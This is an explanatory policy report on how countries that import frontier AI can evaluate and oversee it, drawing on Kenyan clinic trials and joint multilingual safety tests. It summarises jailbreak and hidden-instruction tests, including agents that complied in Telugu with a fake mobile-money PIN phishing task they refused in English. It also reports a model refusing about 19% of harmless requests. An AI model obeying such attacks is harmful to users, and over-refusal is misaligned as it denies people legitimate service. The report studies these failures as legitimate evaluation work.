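# Evaluation and oversight capacity in countries that adopt imported frontier AI

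## What does it take to oversee an AI model made abroad?

Governments have begun to run parts of their clinics, courts and welfare offices with AI models that companies in other countries build, host and update. Many of these are frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available. The same model can summarise a court file, draft a letter and comment on a diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few governments or local firms can pay that, so most states import. An importing state is one whose public services use a frontier model developed under another country's jurisdiction.

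Oversight of an AI model made abroad is the power and practice of approving, monitoring, correcting and withdrawing it. Oversight depends on evaluation, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines as empirical tests that show how safe a model or system is, what it can do and what risks it carries. An audit is a narrower, structured and independent examination of one specific system, with documented findings. An inspector can take a sample of an imported medicine to a laboratory, but an imported model usually stays on its supplier's machines, and people in the importing country use it together with a good deal of local software.

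### One request and the parties it passes through

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during the visit and raises an alert at signs of a possible error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works in unusual detail. Penda is private, so the Kenyan authorities acted as approvers, not buyers. The technical setup would look much the same in a public clinic.

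OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician recorded a blood count and a negative test for streptococcus, then entered a diagnosis of acute bacterial tonsillitis. When a clinician moves on from certain fields, such as "diagnosis", the records software sends the notes, without patient identifiers, to GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI. The software also sends a prompt from Penda containing Kenyan disease patterns, local clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves a green, yellow or red signal. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. In this case, the reason was that the blood count pointed to anaemia, which the diagnosis left out. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

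The notes travel through an application programming interface (API). With API access, a customer uses the model over the internet, on the supplier's servers, and sees only what goes in and what comes out. Each party along the way has its own partial view:

| Party | Sees | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's inner workings; prompts and answers while logs last | The model, its filters, the terms of use | The model in full; the clinic's tool only with the clinic's help |
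| Cloud host, if there is one | Traffic and, for some models, its content | Where the model runs and which models are on offer | The hosted service |
| Local software firm and the clinic's technical staff | Full notes, prompts and answers | Prompts, alert thresholds, choice of model | The whole tool, from the outside |
| Ministry or county | Whatever the applicant or seller submits | Permission, purchase, contract terms | As much as its staff and contract allow |
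| Official (here the clinician) | The patient, the notes, the alert | The final decision | Single cases, by professional judgement |
| Citizen (here the patient) | The treatment, and perhaps not the alert | Consent, or a complaint | Almost nothing |

The first two rows vary with the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, though some customers can obtain an exemption. It offers storage in ten regions but runs its models within the chosen region in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. None of the ten is in Africa or Latin America, so a Kenyan ministry could not insist on local processing over this API. The terms differ for buyers who use a model through a cloud company. AWS's *Data retention* says that when a customer uses Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud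 arm keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Amazon's staff may read them, but Anthropic does not receive them. An investigator tracing a harmful answer would have to know which route the request took, and would have about a month before the records were deleted.

Users know best how they will use a model, but they may not know about limitations that others found further up the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture. These gaps in knowledge matter because a system's components interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves messages about late nights and deadlines, a second classifies the case as a crisis, and a third writes a therapeutic reply. The passing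 complaint becomes a formal report on file, a problem that testing the language model alone would not have revealed.

Laws can also fail to cover organizations between a model's developer and its users. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) defines a downstream developer as any actor that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. Penda wrote instructions for GPT-4o but did not retrain it. On a strict reading, Penda might fall outside the definition, even though its instructions determine which omissions cause the system to interrupt a clinician.

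### The model, the system and the outcome

A test can examine a model, a system or an outcome. The model is the trained component. The system is the model together with everything that makes it usable. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, with its chat interface, content processing and web access, as an example of a system. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, makes the same distinction, treating models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. The outcome is what happens to people, such as whether a patient recovers or a claimant receives the correct benefit.

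The anaemia case shows how much these differ. To pass a test of the model, GPT-4o has to recognise from a low haemoglobin value and small red cells that a patient is probably anaemic, which a medical examination paper can check. The system has to issue the alert at the right moment and only when it is needed, which is harder to get right from a distance. In the first weeks of live use, AI Consult issued alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, although Penda's clinics do not routinely take a child's blood pressure. No examination of GPT-4o would have exposed this, because the problem was that an alert rule did not match the clinics' routine. Even a well-timed alert benefits the patient only if the clinician acts on it and the treatment works.

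Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model spots 95 of every 100 overlooked anaemias, the software shows 90% of those alerts in time, clinicians act on 60% of the alerts they see, and 80% of the patients concerned obtain and take the treatment. About 41 of the 100 patients would then be treated (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80). A model that spots 99 would raise the total to 43. Keeping the original model but persuading clinicians to act on 80% of the alerts they see would raise it to 55.

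For this reason the Penda study measured the links separately. Independent physicians rated the final notes for errors, and Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit to ask whether they felt better. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 specialists helped write for low- and middle-income countries, uses a finer, four-level scale: whether the AI system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves their lives. The first level is called "model evaluation" but covers the data, models and software together. A ministry that receives a "model evaluation" from a supplier should therefore ask what the supplier tested.

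### Four jobs

*Testing before use.* The playbook's minimum for the first level is two or three criteria, at least one of them about safety, a pass mark fixed in advance, and 30 to 50 sample interactions with ideal answers. Experts review the system's responses against those answers. This takes an engineer, some clinicians or caseworkers, and local cases in the languages people use. A test this small catches only gross failures. If the system passed all 50 cases and they were drawn at random from real use, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

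How thoroughly an auditor can test a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and read the answers. White-box access opens the model's internal workings, so the auditor can mount stronger attacks on the model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers documents on training methods, data and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the weakest form but also the minimum an audit should have, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Black-box access will often be enough for a ministry that wants to know whether a tool can handle the ministry's own case notes, but it is much less adequate for finding behaviour that ordinary queries do not reveal.

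The European Union has unusually broad legal power to oversee AI models. The European Commission, its executive, may evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's API, source code, weights (the numbers that training produces) and hosting infrastructure, along with any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. The power covers legal compliance and large-scale risks from the model, but not whether a tool suits a particular setting, such as a clinic in Lisbon. A country without such a law has to get access through a contract or the developer's goodwill.

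*Approval or purchase.* Someone must have the authority to refuse a model. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* reports that the World Health Organization advises governments to assign an existing or new agency to assess and approve large models for health care "as resources permit". Where no agency has that authority, the purchasing contract is the main means of control. The work requires lawyers, procurement officers and at least one person who can read a test report critically. They need the test results, the supplier's terms and a description of the exact configuration on offer, but they can work without direct access to the model if they trust whoever had it. The configuration matters because Penda designed AI Consult so that its staff can easily switch models, and an approval that named the tool but not the model version would also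 cover versions that nobody had tested. In Nairobi, the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency, the county and an ethics committee approved a study, which is a narrower decision than licensing a product for general use.

*Monitoring in use.* Data is the scarce input for monitoring a model in use. An overseer needs to know which version ran, what it answered, what the official then did and what happened to the citizen. As the table above shows, different parties hold this information, so the most important legal power is to make the developer, the host and the local firm hand over logs and report incidents. Analysts can then track simple signals. Penda tracked the share of visits in which a red alert appeared and the clinician left the problem uncorrected, and its staff filed reports of possible harm to patients. With ordinary API access, a ministry can also rerun its original test cases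 after each update. The WHO guidance calls for compulsory audits by independent third parties after large-scale release, with published results broken down by group, such as age or disability. Methods are unsettled even in the richest countries. A report on monitoring after deployment by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, drew on three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

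*Correction or withdrawal.* Who can fix a fault depends on where it is. Penda can adjust a badly set alert threshold. If GPT-4o itself misread Kiswahili notes, Penda could work around the weakness or change models, but only OpenAI could alter GPT-4o. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine providers for breaches of the Act. A small importing state would struggle to enforce such measures against a foreign company, but it can order its own clinics to stop using a tool. It can do this without access to the model, but it needs a list of where each version runs, an official with the authority to decide, and staff who can keep the service going without the tool.

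### Ways around the supplier, and who needs them

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. This gives testers white-box access and a version that changes only if the user changes it, but the user has to supply the computers and engineers. Neumann and Singh point out that the software around an open model can remain as opaque as before. A ministry that runs a foreign open-weight model in its own data centre is still importing AI, though it depends less on the supplier's continuing cooperation.

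A state can also use tests run by others. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and some of these institutes run joint testing exercises. Medicines regulators have an older practice called reliance, in which a regulator uses the assessment of a trusted counterpart, known as the reference authority, but still makes its own decision. Reliance avoids repeating work when the foreign results also apply locally. A foreign assessment of a model may apply locally, but an assessment of the system will do so only if the local version is nearly the same, and an assessment of the outcome depends on clinics and patients that the foreign authority never saw.

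A wealthy state whose tax office runs on an American model counts as an importer just as Kenya does, and its wealth does not by itself give it evaluators. According to Adan and colleagues, independent evaluation requires freedom from undue influence by developers and infrastructure providers, the operational ability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts. The Penda study, which OpenAI funded and co-wrote, would not meet the first requirement. Money helps with all three, but a government also has to create the institution, hire for it and negotiate access. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten member institutes in three international joint exercises. Two institutes had no documented run of a model in any of the exercises, one from Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, and one from Canada, a wealthy country. The records do not show whether Canada chose that role or lacked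 an alternative, and either country might have been able to run the tests.

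## Why can a model that passed tests abroad fail where it is used?

A test result shows how a model answered certain questions, in a certain language, under the tester's conditions. When a clinic or welfare office in another country adopts the model, the model stays the same but the language, rules, patients and equipment around it change. Its performance can then drop, which is called transfer failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises discussions among government bodies that test frontier models, reports agreement that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. It lists how to test whole systems, and not just models, as an open question.

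### Language

Models learn largely from text on the web, which contains little writing in most African languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web text for training models. It also compared scores on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Google's Gemma 2 27B averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages. Its successor, Gemma 3 27B, scored 79.5 and 52.6, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 81.0 and 67.0. The gap ranged from 37 points to 14, though even GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best models.

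The size of the gap also depends on the task. GPT-4.1 was nearly as good in African languages as in English at recognising what a user wanted (84.4 against 87.8), but much worse at mathematics (59.9 against 82.4). Such a model might send citizens' messages to the right office but miscalculate their benefits.

Published scores for newer models are high but lack detail. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 93.2%, 92.9% and 90.5% on three multilingual tests, according to a reader's list of scores from the model's June 2026 system card. An average over many languages can stay above 90% even when a model does much worse in one of them.

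Language also affects cost and speed. Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into fragments called tokens, and suppliers usually charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that, with one of OpenAI's tokenizers, Swahili takes about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Zulu 2.3 times and Amharic 7.4 times. With Gemma 4's tokenizer, Amharic takes 2.5 times as many. A clinic that writes its notes in Amharic could therefore pay more and wait longer for the same answer, by an amount that depends on the model it chose.

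### Two joint tests in eleven languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of an international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. They ran the same safety tests in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Human annotators marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and a third model marked the answers separately.

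On average, annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result, but some results were much worse than these averages suggest. In a run by the Japanese team, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. French and English differed by only about one point overall, yet both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on this type of attack. On privacy, though, English scored 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

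Some of the acceptable answers were based on a misreading of the question. One Telugu prompt asked whether a named pupil at Bunkyo High School was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. A model garbled the details into "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" and then refused to discuss private individuals. The Telugu reviewer marked many other answers harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. Such answers count as successes in a safety test, but an irrelevant reply to a patient's question about a drug dose is not safe.

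The second exercise tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or file search. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. To pass, an agent had to refuse a malicious request, ignore a hostile instruction hidden in a file or web page, or complete an ordinary request without revealing anything sensitive. Refusing an ordinary request counted as a failure.

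The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%. In Kiswahili the two models passed 51% and 20%, and in Hindi 48% and 26%. Together they averaged about 35% in Kiswahili, 37% in Hindi and 40% in English. With one run of 156 tasks per model, differences this small could be chance. The Telugu result is less likely to be chance, because the larger model's pass rate was about 25 points lower in Telugu than in English. One task told the agents to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

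Human marking is expensive, so a tester with little money would prefer to use another model. The table shows how often automated judges disagreed with human annotators. The agent exercise had two judges, a large closed model and a smaller open one, and their figures appear in that order.

| Language | Chat exercise | Agents, fraud tasks | Agents, leakage tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% or less | 12%, 16% | 20%, 34% |
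| French | 8.3% | 10%, 14% | 20%, 34% |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9%, 16% | 25%, 28% |
| Hindi | Not included | 27%, 44% | 25%, 52% |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30%, 38% | 45%, 45% |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Roughly 35–40% | Roughly 35–40% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | 34%, 45% | 52%, 65% |

Seah and colleagues name Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili as the languages with the most disagreement. Mandarin's figures in the table are worse, but partly because some runs broke down and humans could not grade them either. The exercise did not isolate the cause of the disagreement, but its details suggest several. The smaller judge supports only English, according to its developer, and on one fraud task it correctly failed the English run but passed the Telugu one. The agents' behaviour also mattered. On Kiswahili fraud tasks, the smaller judge disagreed with humans about 22% of the larger agent's runs and 53% of the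 smaller agent's. The smaller agent often switched to English or asked for more input when it should have refused, which made its runs hard to classify.

A language's scarcity online is therefore only part of the explanation. In the chat exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese (18.9%), a language with plenty of digital text. Its most common mistake there was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the agent exercise, too, judges were usually more lenient than people. An institute that relied on automated marking alone would tend to overstate how safe a system is.

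### Have newer models closed the safety gap?

Earlier studies reviewed in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that users could get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating a harmful request into a low-resource language. For the strongest models, that gap has almost closed, at least in the languages researchers have retested. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated one such test with 13 models. They gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was less safe in them by 2.8 points, Mistral Large 3 by 8.8 and the small Llama 3.1-8B by 17.4. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, showed no such weakness,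 so a ministry that wants to host its own model needs results for that exact model.

In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. The researchers used elaborate prompts to disguise requests about terrorism, weapons, crime and military secrets. Across 14 models, answers in Korean scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale of harm. When the researchers made the same requests directly, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Safety in a second language therefore depends on how people phrase their requests. A low harm score may also partly reflect excessive caution. One Korean-built model, Solar Open, refused about 19% of harmless requests, which would frustrate many legitimate users of a public service.

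### Local law and clinical guidelines

A model can be fluent in a language and still apply another country's rules. In the multilingual exercise, translators wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but reviewers judged the answers by the laws and customs facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some requests that were meant to be malicious no longer were. On one Korean prompt, only one of the two models gave an answer that matched Korean law. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but then planned one from China to Korea.

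Rules also change after a model's training ends. Korean testers noticed that when a prompt contained a word such as "currently", the models often answered as if the date were several years earlier. In a clinic, a model could make the same mistake and recommend a drug the health ministry has since replaced, and in a welfare office it could quote last year's income limit.

The natural remedy is to put the current guideline in the prompt, as Penda Health did in Nairobi. Someone then has to keep the text up to date and test that the model follows it when it contradicts what the model learned in training. The most useful test cases are those where the local and foreign rules give different answers, because a model that has learned only the foreign rule will pass all the others.

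### Different patients

The same haemoglobin reading can mean different things in different populations, which matters for diagnosing anaemia, the condition the Nairobi tool spotted in the previous section's example. People who live at high altitude normally have more haemoglobin, so the World Health Organization's thresholds for anaemia rise with elevation. A reading that is normal in Mombasa, at sea level, may indicate anaemia in Nairobi, at about 1,700 metres. A model that applies the sea-level threshold will miss mild cases in Nairobi even if it reads the number correctly.

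Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom an alert system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Both can change when the system is used in a different population. Patients who arrive late, with advanced disease, may be easier to recognise than those in the original study, while patients with several infections at once may be harder.

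### Different base rates

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same, the meaning of an alert changes with the base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts the correct alerts, and the bottom line adds the false ones. Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients:

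| Base rate | Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV | Missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 360 | 60 | 86% | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 |

A diagnostic model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in half of its alerts at a hospital abroad where 10% of patients have the condition. In a village clinic where 1% of patients have it, 11 of every 12 alerts would be wrong. For half of the alerts to be right there too, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%. Similarly, if a welfare office used a system with the same error rates to look for fraud, and 1% of claims were fraudulent, 11 of every 12 claimants it flagged would be innocent.

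Moving the system to a population with a higher base rate causes the opposite problem. At a base rate of 10%, about 1 in 80 patients without an alert has the condition, but at 40% it is about 1 in 14. Clinicians who learned to rely on the absence of an alert in the first setting would be wrong to do so in the second.

High detection rates can mislead for the same reason. In the agent exercise, the Canadian team suggested screening prompts with a small safety filter, which labelled 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts as harmful. But 50 of the 79 leakage tasks began with an innocent user's request. If the filter received all 79, it must have flagged nearly all the innocent requests too, and a service that used it would block almost everyone.

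### Different working conditions

False alerts take up staff time. If a clinician needs five minutes to deal with each alert, the clinic with a 10% base rate spends 15 hours per 1,000 patients and finds 90 people, or ten minutes per person found. The clinic with a 1% base rate spends nine hours and finds nine people, or an hour per person. A hospital with spare nurses might accept that, but a clinic with one clinician and a full waiting room would probably start to ignore the alerts.

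Records also differ between places. A system developed where every patient has years of laboratory results may perform poorly where files contain little more than today's notes. Even when a record is complete, a system can fail to find it if the spelling is inconsistent. In the Telugu tests, translators had written people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the simulated tools, but the models sometimes converted the names back into English letters, so the search found nobody. On tasks about sensitive information, about 14% of the larger agent's Telugu runs ended in a technical failure, compared with 1.3% in English. A health ministry whose registers spell the same surname in two scripts is likely to have similar problems.

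A model on a foreign server also needs a working connection during the consultation. If the connection drops, no alert appears, and the clinician may assume the model found no problem unless the screen shows that the check did not run. The joint exercises could not measure this because their agents worked with simulated tools. A local pilot can measure it if someone records failed and delayed requests along with wrong answers.

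### How many local cases a test needs

The number of cases a ministry needs to collect for its own evidence depends on how high a failure rate it wants to rule out. If a system handles *n* randomly chosen cases without a serious failure, the highest rate of serious failure compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by *n*. That limit is almost 6% for the 50-case test in the previous section and about 1% for 300 cases without a serious failure.

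Estimating an error rate precisely takes more cases than ruling out a high one. To measure an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, a ministry needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,800 cases. If the system errs in 5% of English cases and 8% of Kiswahili cases, the ministry needs about 1,050 cases in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on every one of those 2,100 cases, the marking takes 350 hours in total, or almost nine working weeks for one person.

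Large failures take far fewer cases to find. About 60 per language would usually reveal a drop as big as the 25 points in Telugu. A sensible first step is therefore a small test for gross failures in every language the service uses, and the ministry can save the large samples for systems that pass. Using the same cases in both languages also reduces the number needed, provided that the model tends to get the same ones wrong in both.

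These figures assume independent cases that resemble real use, so asking the model the same question ten times does not make ten cases. Only cases of the relevant kind count. To show that a system misses no more than about 1% of patients with a disease, testers need 300 patients who have it. If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 300 means checking about 30,000, unless a hospital already has confirmed cases on file.

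### Why a human reviewer does not settle the matter

Many deployments rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, makes this safeguard less reliable. People follow wrong advice they would have rejected from a colleague, and they overlook problems the system does not flag. The second error is harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts them to check.

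Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of English cases and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, so 1% of cases end in a wrong decision. In a second language, the system is wrong in 15% of cases and busier reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, so 6% of cases end in a wrong decision. Reviewers still catch most errors, but wrong decisions are six times as common. Reviewers can also miss the same things as the system. A nurse who has never seen a new treatment guideline cannot notice that the model's advice departs from it.

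Wrong answers often look like right ones. In the agent exercise, annotators found at least 95% of outputs comprehensible in every language, although the agents failed most of the tasks. A model's expressed confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) cites earlier research in five high-resource languages showing that models often express great certainty when they are wrong, and that people rely heavily on such expressions.

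Grimbly also tested whether a model's internal confidence could tell staff which answers to check. The study gave seven modest-sized open-weight models multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. In English, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time. In the African languages the figure was 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. To keep to its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions by itself, and people would have to handle the rest. Adjusting the confidence scores did not help, because it did not change which answers ranked above others in confidence.

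Difficulty may explain part of this result. When Grimbly compared the African-language answers with answers to only the hardest English questions, the gap almost disappeared. Frontier models may also do better than the small ones in the study. But whatever the cause, a ministry choosing a small model that it can run itself cannot save much staff time by checking only the model's low-confidence answers.

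The people who mark safety tests can be influenced in the same way. In the multilingual exercise, annotators could see the automated judge's verdict, and Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered their own verdicts after reading the model's output. The organisers of the agent exercise kept the judge's verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid this influence. Disagreement in Kiswahili rose from 5% or less in the multilingual exercise to around 40% in the agent exercise. The tasks were also harder and the models were different, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from hiding the verdicts.

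The same precaution could help in a clinic or welfare office. Staff can record their own judgment before they see the system's output, at least in a sample of cases, and managers can compare the two. Reviewers also need enough time to disagree. Someone has to check a random sample of the cases the system did not flag, because the people it overlooked are among them.

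## What have trials and audits of AI in clinics found?

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary-care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. Together they are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, an average of $50,000 per clinic (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The plan starts in Rwanda, and Bill Gates said at Davos that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria would follow (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

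OpenAI describes African leaders and medical experts as directing the work, with itself and the foundation as backers. Neither OpenAI nor Gates (2026), in *Expanding access to health care through AI*, named the tools, the model behind them or the body that would approve them. OpenAI promised to learn openly and to measure success by what improves care for patients and health workers, but it named no evaluator, comparison group or date for results.

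Rwanda's own aims are easier to test. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told the Davos audience that the country wants decision-support tools for its more than 60,000 community health workers. She said about 70% of their cases are malaria. A blood test can show whether a tool diagnosed malaria correctly. Ingabire also said the government was talking to Anthropic about a health-planning platform, so OpenAI is not the only possible supplier.

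When Gates visited Rwanda in July, *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (allAfrica, 2026) still described a pilot and repeated the target of 1,000 clinics, but did not say how many had started. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reported that in September the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The most direct evidence of what such money might buy in primary care comes from Penda Health in Kenya, where researchers have tested AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes, in two studies.

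### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool.

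Korom and colleagues found that, after a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Their figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. The tool missed many of the treatment errors. The reviewing doctors found one in 34% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green, meaning no concerns.

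The benefit depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which was too small to distinguish from chance, to 13%. A ministry that bought the software but did no coaching might get a reduction closer to 4%. It should also plan for longer consultations, because the median consultation took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

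The error counts are uncertain. In the 1,387 cases where two doctors rated the same notes, their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would not favour either group, but the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the notes, the fall in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. They suggest this may be partly because a language model had already checked those notes as clinicians wrote them.

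About 60% of patients did not answer Penda's follow-up calls. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could explain. Staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but one infant with low oxygen died after the tool generated several red alerts. The alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At the time, alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them.

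### A randomised trial with patients' health as the main result

Four days after that study ended, a separate team began a trial of an almost identical version of the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The team enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

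The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%).

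These totals slightly favour the clinicians without AI, but the adjusted result leans towards the tool. An odds ratio compares the odds of failure in two groups, and here a value below 1 favours the tool. The raw totals give (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or 1.08. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

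The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse for reasons unrelated to the tool, they would raise the AI group's total. Invented figures for two clinics show the effect:

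| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients with AI have a quarter fewer failures within each clinic, but more failures overall because most of them attend clinic A. Adjusting for individual clinical officers similarly stops one officer with many patients and many failures from dominating the comparison. The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide to the tool's effect, but it does not establish a benefit because the interval includes 1.

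### What the trial could detect

The team planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it had little chance of confirming a smaller effect. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A similar trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to reliably detect a reduction of five per 1,000. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer than treatment failures, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a change in those. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

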